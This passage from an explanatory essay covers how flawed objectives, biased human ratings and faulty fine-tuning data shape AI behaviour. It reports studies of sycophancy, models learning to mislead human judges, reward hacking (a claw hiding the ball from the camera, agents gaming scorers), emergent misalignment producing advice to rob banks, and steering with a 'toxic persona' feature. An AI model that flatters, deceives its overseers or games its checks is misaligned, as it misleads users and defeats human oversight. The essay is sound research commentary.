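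The theorem prover and the driving model come from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua. Mathematics is an unusually easy case because, once someone has stated a theorem precisely, the checker tests for exactly what the developers want, which is a valid proof. In the driving example, the labels are the paths that human drivers took. Many drivers don't stop fully at stop signs, so even a model that imitated them perfectly would break the law.

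The boat race belongs in the same cell as the health algorithm. In both cases, the designers supplied a measure that did not match their aim, and the system did well on it, even though one measure reflected racial inequality and the other was only a game score. The health algorithm fits the definition of goal failure as competent pursuit of an unintended goal, but in a limited way, because it could only produce a score. An agent with the same objective and some control over treatment might have made its predictions more accurate by influencing what the hospital spent.

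A system trained on faulty labels may do less harm if it fails to follow them. The hiring classifier that could not distinguish the two groups of applicants matched the raters' labels less closely than one that had access to each applicant's group, but made better decisions.

#### Why CoinRun is different

The difference between the health algorithm and CoinRun can be stated in terms of J. Let f* be the rule the designers wanted and g the rule that training produced. For the health algorithm,

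J(f*) > J(g)

because a rule that ranked patients by need would have predicted costs less accurately. Training therefore favoured the wrong rule, and more data of the same kind would have favoured it more reliably. For CoinRun, in training,

J(f*) = J(g)

because running to the right always led to the coin. The designers' intended rule was among the best available, and training simply gave no reason to prefer it.

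One could still call CoinRun's objective misspecified, since the effective objective includes the training sample, which had no levels with the coin elsewhere. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a cow detector that may rely on grass and miss a cow on sand if all its training pictures show cows in grassy fields. They count the choice of pictures as part of the gap between the proxy and the true objective. But "misspecified" then covers any training that fails to rule out every unintended goal, which is probably nearly all training. It also obscures a practical difference, since the hospital's developer would have to replace the label, while Langosco and colleagues could keep their reward and move the coin.

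#### Unrepresentative samples

A shortage of examples from one group is also a poor fit for the idea of a misspecified objective, although it does resemble one when the model is so simple that it must apply one rule to everyone. Suppose two groups are equally large in the population, but the first supplies 950 of the 1,000 training examples and the second supplies 50. Judged against a balanced sample, the average penalty gives the first group's error rates almost twice the weight they should have, and the second group's a tenth. Training a model limited to one rule will then improve accuracy for the first group by reducing it for the second.

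A more flexible classifier can make a separate prediction for each group, so the weights do not affect which rule has the lowest expected loss. But it may have too few examples from the smaller group to find that rule. If 60 per cent of each group are suitable, an estimate of that proportion from 50 people is typically off by about 7 percentage points, and one from 950 people by less than 2. This failure is incompetence, because the objective is fine and the classifier is bad at meeting it.

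Some selected samples behave like wrong labels. In Rambachan and Roth's model of police searches, selection changed the proportion of guilty people among those who looked alike in the data, and no amount of data would have corrected it. Selection causes this problem when it changes the mix of labels among people who look alike in the data, rather than only the number of people of each kind.

Bias can arise even when the sample is representative and every label is correct. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) argues that missing data, and not only biased data, can disadvantage a group, because uncertainty makes it harder to identify the group's qualified members. Suppose 70 per cent of people in each of two groups would repay a loan, and a bank lends to anyone with at least an 80 per cent chance of repaying. The first group has detailed credit records, which show that half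 its members have a 90 per cent chance and the other half a 50 per cent chance. The second group has no useful records, so the bank assigns everyone in it the average of 70 per cent. The bank lends to half of the first group and none of the second, although the groups are equally reliable. At a cut-off of 60 per cent, it would lend to half of the first group and everyone in the second. In both cases, the labels are correct and better records would help the bank.

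#### Rare cases and many requirements

A perfectly representative sample can also produce the wrong objective. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare two driving models, one of which imitates people better on wide, easy roads but worse in rare hazards. Suppose hazards occur in one of every 1,000 situations. If that model's loss is 0.01 lower than the other's in ordinary driving and 5 higher in hazards, its average loss is still about 0.005 lower. Training would select it, although it might be far more dangerous.

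Their solution is to replace the single average with many separate requirements. Each has its own loss ℓ, its own data distribution D and a maximum acceptable loss τ. Training then tries to minimise the probability that a requirement drawn at random is violated:

P(E_x∼D [ℓ(f, x)] > τ)

Once the model imitates ordinary driving well enough, training no longer rewards further improvement there, so that improvement cannot make up for hitting obstacles. A developer could use the same approach to set a maximum error rate for each group of people. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's training method already adapts an established technique for fair classification.

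But their guarantees cover only the population of requirements that someone has chosen to represent. If the same prejudiced raters had labelled the data for all of them, a classifier that shared the raters' prejudice could meet every requirement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that faithfully express people's intentions is an unsolved problem.

### Whose intention counts?

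Calling an objective misspecified requires saying whose intention it failed to express. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of society, including everyone the system affects. They point out that Christian defined the alignment problem partly as getting models to "do what we want" without specifying who "we" are.

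In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Ted wants a CV-screening program free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the data. The program learns to use names, addresses and colleges instead, and makes biased decisions. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted did not want it. In another example, Mark builds a system that recommends posts to keep people on a social network, finds that it increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. This is a failure of social alignment. Korinek and Balwit then imagine that Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. The system and its effects are the same, but this is now a failure of direct alignment too, because he gave the system too narrow a goal.

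Similarly, if Ted were a bigot, his program would be directly aligned. Korinek and Balwit describe unfair discrimination as an externality, a harm that falls on people who never agreed to bear it. The health algorithm's label could also have been correct for a different owner, such as an insurer that only wanted to know which patients would be expensive. The objective would no longer be misspecified from the owner's point of view, but using the scores to allocate care would put Black patients at the same disadvantage.

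Korinek and Balwit attribute Ted's problem to implementation, the last of three steps after deciding on a goal and conveying it to the system. The comparison of labels and penalties suggests that the mistake came earlier, when Ted conveyed the wrong goal by supplying biased examples. The program then implemented that goal well. Korinek and Balwit say, though, that the steps cannot be cleanly separated.

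Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, argues that most definitions of fairness favour the decision-maker. In a standard economic model, an employer hires anyone whose expected contribution to profits is greater than the wage. Tests for bias then classify the employer's decisions as biased if it could earn more by hiring more people from one group and fewer from another, and as fair otherwise. Kasy imagines a company whose algorithm passes over two Black employees for promotion because it predicts that one is more likely to have children and the other to care for elderly relatives. In this example, an economist testifies that the algorithm is unbiased because it maximises profits as intended.

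Kasy would instead judge such decisions by their effects on people's welfare, with extra weight for those who are worse off. The promotion algorithm belongs in the same cell of the table as the theorem prover if we go by the company's intention, but it belongs with the health algorithm by Kasy's standard, because predicted profit is a poor measure of welfare. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, whose model gives the policymaker a social welfare function and the algorithm's designer a separate private objective. LaCroix goes further, arguing that a sufficiently complex system cannot be completely aligned with everyone, since people want conflicting things.

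It is not always clear whether a system is socially aligned either. Korinek and Balwit accept that no general method can combine everyone's preferences into a complete ranking of outcomes. They would therefore count a system as socially misaligned only where it goes against widely shared preferences, such as the preference for not actively discriminating against minorities. A bigot's hiring program is misaligned by this standard, but the standard would not settle the dispute over COMPAS, in which both sides wanted a fair score and disagreed about which measure of fairness to use.

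Nobody wanted the CoinRun agent to run past the coin, so its behavior was a failure no matter whose intentions one considers. Biased labels, however, often record what somebody did want, such as an employer who preferred to hire men. Korinek and Balwit expect more robust engineering to be the main remedy for failures of direct alignment, whereas failures of social alignment usually involve a conflict of interest and need laws or social norms. Ted would correct his program's labels as soon as he understood the problem, but a bigot would have to be forced to correct them.

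## What happens when biased human ratings become the reward?

A classifier trained on prejudiced ratings of job applicants only has to predict those ratings. Chatbot developers usually train a reward model on human ratings, then train the chatbot to score highly on that model. The reward model can inherit the raters' errors, just as the hiring classifier can. The chatbot then learns whatever earns a high score, as the boat-racing agent did, and this can include behavior that scores well only because of the raters' errors.

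### From ratings to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that has already learned to write. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, a rater picks the better one, and the developers repeat this for many prompts.

To turn these choices into numbers, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and it assumes that the chance of a rater preferring y to another answer y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

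P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer 1 point ahead wins 73 per cent of the time, and one 3 points ahead wins 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one answer to another, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

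Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One answer agrees and the other corrects the mistake. Careful raters would choose the correction 70 per cent of the time, putting it 0.85 points ahead. The actual raters like a friendly tone, and 60 per cent of them choose the answer that agrees, putting it 0.41 points ahead. The formula uses only the raters' choices, not the accuracy of the answers. If the careful raters had instead clicked the wrong button one time in five, the correction would still have won 62 per cent of comparisons and led by 0.49 points. Random mistakes shrink the difference, as in the label-error formula, but an error that raters share can reverse it.

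This kind of error produces sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when raters' choices will make a reward model favour agreement with a user's false belief. This happens when the average of the log-odds, ln[P/(1 − P)], is positive, where P is the probability that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. Winning most comparisons is therefore not enough. Suppose raters compare one correction with ten agreeing answers. Nine of the agreeing answers each beat the correction 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. The average is then about −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement lower on average, even though agreement wins 54 per cent of comparisons.

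In the last stage, developers adjust the chatbot to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π is the trained chatbot's probability of producing each answer, and π_base is the original chatbot's. The KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training optimises more strongly for the reward. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

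Suppose the original model agreed with the mistake about the Great Wall 20 per cent of the time, and the agreeing answer scores 0.41 points higher. The trained model agrees 27 per cent of the time with β = 1, 66 per cent with β = 5 and 94 per cent with β = 10. Although the raters were fairly evenly divided, a model trained hard on their choices gives the wrong answer almost every time. If the original model had agreed only once in 1,000 answers, the trained model would agree less than 1 per cent of the time at β = 5. Shapira and colleagues find that the effect largely disappears when the original model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes.

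A reward can be faulty in two ways. If a program checks the answers and gives wrong ones high scores, someone has specified the check badly. If the reward comes from people's preferences, a systematic bias in it reflects how those people chose. In this second case, the reward has inherited a human bias and is also a misspecified objective, at least if the developers wanted accurate answers.

### Picking the best of a hundred

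Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the chatbot. They generate N answers to a prompt and show the user the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. Best-of-N is useful for seeing how optimisation changes an error because its effect is easy to calculate.

Suppose an answer's reward is its quality plus the raters' error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0. If quality has a variance of 1 and error a variance of 0.25, the reward has a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-rated of 100 answers has an average reward of about 2.8. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, of the variance in reward, so on average it also accounts for 80 per cent of that answer's lead over the mean.

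| Answers generated | Winner's average reward | Part that is quality | Part that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.45 | 0.86 |

These raters overrate some answers and underrate others, and their errors average zero. But they overrate the highest-rated of 100 answers by 0.56 on average, because overrated answers are more likely to be rated highest. An auditor who checked the ratings of randomly chosen answers would find no average bias, yet users would tend to see overrated answers. A classifier that only predicted the ratings would not have this problem.

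Selection is still worthwhile here, since the winner's quality keeps rising with N. That can change if large errors are much more common than a normal distribution implies. With normal errors, an answer with a reward of 10 has an expected quality of 8. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above any large number t is 1/t³. Then one answer in 1,000 has an error above 10, while fewer than one in 10²² has a quality above 10. Nearly all answers that score 10 therefore do so because of a large error, and their expected quality is only about 0.4. For answers that score 100, it is about 0.04.

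*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. As the minimum acceptable reward rises, the expected quality of the answers that pass falls back to that of an answer picked at random. The proof assumes that quality has a finite average and is independent of the error in the reward. It also assumes that extreme quality is much rarer than extreme error, and that the error is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially.

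The KL penalty may not help in that case. If a chatbot behaves as before 99.9 per cent of the time and otherwise gives an answer with an error above 1,000, its average reward rises by more than 1. The original model would have given such answers once in a billion attempts, but the KL divergence is still only about 0.013. By giving more extreme answers more rarely, the chatbot could gain as much reward with an even smaller divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist but not that training would find them.

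They also prove a more reassuring result. If quality and error are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit. Real errors probably do depend on quality, and the result can then fail even without heavy tails. For example, if raters judge very good and very bad answers perfectly but make large errors about middling ones, the highest scores can go to middling answers that they overrated.

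Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or parts of words) and 16,000 chatbot-written texts, and searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although one plot was ambiguous and no search can cover every possible text. Catastrophic failure from heavy tails therefore looks unlikely for these two models. Yet earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that optimising too hard against a reward model eventually made answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because error and quality were not independent, so the features that earned undeserved reward also lowered quality.

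### Do raters prefer agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential study of raters' part in sycophancy. The researchers first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user asked "Are you sure?" about an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA 2 fell by up to 27 per cent.

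To see whether raters were responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from data that Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. They fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which answer the rater had preferred, and it was correct for 71.3 per cent of the pairs not used to fit it. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features, though raters also favoured truthful answers. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points when the others were equal.

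A later analysis suggests that raters' lean toward agreement is less consistent than it first appeared. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the same data and two other collections, including one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A rater who prefers an answer that agrees with a true statement hasn't made a mistake. Sharma and colleagues' feature did not distinguish such cases from flattery, so the 2023 result probably overstates how much raters reward harmful sycophancy.

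In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues separated agreement from accuracy by comparing answers that convincingly endorsed each of 266 common misconceptions with answers that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. This comparison favoured the sycophantic answers, because the bare corrections gave no explanation and the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 per cent of the time.

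Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. These workers were not the users who held the false beliefs, so they had no reason to feel flattered by a response that agreed with them. They also could not look anything up, and presumably some of them found those responses convincing.

Shapira and colleagues describe two ways raters might come to favour agreement. They may choose the answer that seems kinder to the user, or they may share the user's misconception and choose the answer that matches it. The second effect should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than hiring independent raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit for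 another possible source of shared error, shifts in the raters' state.

Optimising against a reward model can increase or reduce sycophancy. Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling from a different model, that model repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences cannot be the only cause.

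Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They took questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion, and generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They then applied best-of-N to a chatbot's own answers. Sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a chatbot more honest on most questions and less honest on a large minority, and an average across all the questions could hide both effects.

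### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

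OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

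A fairly small change in weights could matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings add 2. If the ratings have a weight of 0.3 and the primary signal 0.7, flattery lowers the model's reward by 0.1 points. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, flattery raises it by 0.2. Training would then encourage flattery instead of discouraging it, even though neither signal had changed.

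OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users had also tried the update and seemed to like it. These trials relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the new reward, so they were poorly suited to revealing a fault in that reward. The firm with the prejudiced raters had the same problem when it tested its classifier on those raters' labels. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

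This is good evidence that people's approval can mislead developers in a real product, but weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI says memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse.

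Users who press a thumbs-up button also differ from hired raters because they usually judge answers to their own questions, often about their own lives. Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to cause the most sycophancy.

### More convincing but no more correct

Raters can also reward wrong answers because they can't spot the errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes this worse. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

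For the question task, the researchers used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's judgements of answers to these questions and the other on general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. They noticed that people checked programs by writing a few simple tests, so they rewarded each program for passing the two easiest tests available.

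The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, did not know whether the model had produced the output before or after training, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
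|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. On the question task, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. On the programming task, incorrect programs became harder to read but often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort. When the researchers instead trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

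In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute what the experiment shows after examining the code. They found that the software had cut most of each passage before the model received it. They estimate that in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't determine the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it, so about all the model could learn was how to sound right.

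Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They then cut the passages again while keeping the other changes. Accuracy rose little above guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the original result depended on more than the cut passages. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they re-ran only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the software had also cut short about a third of the problems.

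Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check long documents. Chandna and colleagues objected that the paper never mentioned this, and that the human judges in the earlier work it drew on had other information to check the arguments against.

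The critics seem right that the study doesn't establish how often ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. But it does show that training can make a model more persuasive even when neither the model nor its rater can find the right answer. Some real tasks may be like this, such as summarising a report that the rater has no time to read. In these cases raters make mistakes because they don't know enough, and their mistakes need not favour any group or opinion.

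### Copying an error and exploiting it

A reward model that scores agreement too highly because raters did has inherited their bias, much as a classifier does. Best-of-N sampling, which selects the answer the reward model scores highest, can then make the selected answers more sycophantic even though the chatbot still produces the same mixture of answers. Greater sycophancy after optimisation therefore does not establish that a model is trying to please anyone.

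*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a case that is harder to explain as copying. Researchers used human feedback to train an agent to grab a ball with a mechanical claw. It learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it looked to the human supervisors as if it was holding the ball. The supervisors wanted the agent to grab the ball and had no existing preference for this behavior that it could have copied. They made their mistake only once the agent had tried a movement that looked the same as success from their camera angle. This is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how people or programs measure success.

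The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment resemble the claw more than a copied prejudice. The training reward covered only two simple tests, but the incorrect programs also passed tests that the judges made up later. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler possibility is that a program that handles two easy cases will usually handle other easy cases too. The judges were misled either way, but the simpler explanation doesn't require the model to have learned anything about them.

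*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reserves the term "situationally-aware reward hacking" for a stronger kind of behaviour, in which a model uses what it knows about its supervisors to behave well most of the time and cheat only where it predicts that nobody will notice. The claw could have found its position by trial and error, with no knowledge of cameras or people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closer, because they reasoned about how a scorer would check their work, although the check they tried to get round did not exist.

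Sycophancy is harder to classify as either copied bias or goal failure. A hiring classifier that marks down women does so whoever reads its output, whereas a sycophantic chatbot may agree with one user that a tax is too high and with the next that it is too low. Shapira and colleagues point out that reward models can learn to favour agreement even from data that cover both sides of an issue. An auditor who averaged the chatbot's answers over many users might find no political lean. The chatbot has to pick up what each user believes, which looks more like seeking a person's approval than copying a label. But it could be following a simple rule, "agree with the user", that raters rewarded. Researchers could test this by keeping the user's message the same and changing only what the chatbot is told about who will rate its answer. If the chatbot is seeking approval, it should side with the rater,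 but if it has only learned the rule, it would still side with the user.

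## Can flawed training data give a model bad goals?

A hiring classifier trained on prejudiced ratings makes worse hiring decisions, but the damage stays in hiring. Flawed data can affect a language model much more broadly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took models that already behaved well and fine-tuned them (trained them further on a small, specialised set of examples). The examples were 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to produce arguments for enslaving humans and malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

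### Bad code and bad advice

Two controls helped narrow down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The security holes therefore can't be the whole explanation. It also mattered whether the assistant was doing what the user wanted or quietly handing over something dangerous.

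The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that the rate of misaligned answers was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6 per cent on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the effect in open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 such models became consistently misaligned. It also cites a study by Dickson that found rates well under 1 per cent, though still about ten times higher than before fine-tuning. Dickson's models got slightly worse even when the insecure code had an educational purpose, so such a purpose may not prevent the effect as fully as it first seemed.

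Bad advice has a stronger effect than bad code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either set and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. The incorrect answers caused broad misalignment in every field, and the correct ones did not. When a user asked a copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

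Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results with four open-weight models. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, the models gave misaligned responses 17 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.42 per cent after fine-tuning on sound answers in the same fields. The study used the eight questions selected by Betley and colleagues, so these rates should be compared with the 20 per cent in that earlier work, not the 6 per cent.

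### The character behind the examples

The leading explanation for why a model trained on bad car advice would recommend robbing a bank starts with pretraining. In this first and longest stage of training, a model learns to continue text taken mostly from the web. That text has many kinds of authors and characters, including liars, villains and people being sarcastic. To continue a passage well, the model has to infer what kind of person is speaking. If fine-tuning then strengthens the kind of character who would give bad car advice, it may also strengthen that character's other habits.

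A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose only two characters could be answering coding requests, a careful engineer and a saboteur, and the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the engineer. Each example changes the odds on the saboteur:

new odds = old odds × P(example | saboteur) / P(example | engineer)

If the saboteur writes insecure code 50 per cent of the time and the engineer 5 per cent, each insecure example multiplies the odds in favour of the saboteur by ten. If those odds start at 1 to 1,000, three examples make the two characters equally likely. But when a teacher has asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so the odds stay about the same however many examples there are. This matches the result of Betley and colleagues' teaching control.

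The calculation also suggests why a few bad examples might have no effect. Each secure example multiplies the odds on the saboteur by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, so those odds rise overall only if more than about 22 per cent of the examples are insecure. Wang and colleagues found that the proportion mattered. With 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75 per cent of the examples.

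Training reduces the loss rather than computing these odds. If it computed them, 6,000 insecure examples would turn the model completely into a saboteur, but most of the fine-tuned models' answers remain harmless. Wang and colleagues explain that strengthening a villainous character reduces the loss because it makes the bad answers more probable. A third candidate is the careless programmer, who writes insecure code without wishing anyone harm. It isn't obvious from this account why models so often end up nearer to the saboteur.

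Some of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model saw no examples of bad advice to copy, but it became broadly misaligned in several fields. The researchers suggest that a score alone was enough because the model already had something like a bad character to draw on. The model sometimes named such a character in its written reasoning, for example a "bad boy" persona.

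### Finding the character inside the model

Wang and colleagues also looked for these characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. They had 2.1 million features to choose from. They picked out the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, then tested each one by steering, which adds the feature to the model's activity as it writes:

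h′ = h + αd

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one layer, d is the direction in which the feature changes those numbers, and α is the strength of the push. A negative α weakens the feature.

Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Several others were active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed their misalignment.

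Vetter and colleagues repeated this with publicly available autoencoders. About a fifth of the features they selected could make a well-behaved model misaligned, while features picked at random almost never did. Google's Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time when steered with a single feature that responds to attempts to talk an assistant into an "evil" mode, compared with 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Steering could also reverse misalignment. In Llama 3.1, strengthening a feature connected with claims to be an assistant cut misaligned answers from 23 to 2 per cent.

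*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Erosion may contribute, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It had little safety training to lose, yet it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

It is less clear whether any of this amounts to a bad goal. Vetter and colleagues report that most of the features that caused misalignment involved the pursuit of power and control, which sounds like a goal. But the models in these experiments were answering questions, not pursuing anything over time. The change was also easy to reverse, which a settled goal presumably would not be. After Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code version of GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, its misaligned answers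 fell to 0.1 per cent.

### Numbers that carry a trait

A careful reader could find the holes in the insecure code, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another through data in which a reader would find nothing wrong. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982, and fine-tune a "student" model on the results. The numbers don't mention cats, yet when asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers with something like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

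Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5, and another group found it in a small Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. That explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

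The idea of a character behind the examples doesn't explain subliminal learning very well, since no human reader would guess from a list of numbers that its author loved cats. The trait also came from another model that researchers had instructed to have it, so the effect is not evidence about human prejudice. But the effect does mean that reading training examples may not be enough to predict what a model will learn from them.

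### When cheating spreads

A faulty check can reward cheating directly, so the agents that cheated on tests in 2026 did not need bad examples to copy. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning this kind of reward hacking can lead to misbehaviour well beyond the tests. According to the summary in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), standard alignment training then made the model safe in conversation but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers trained the model on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad conduct.

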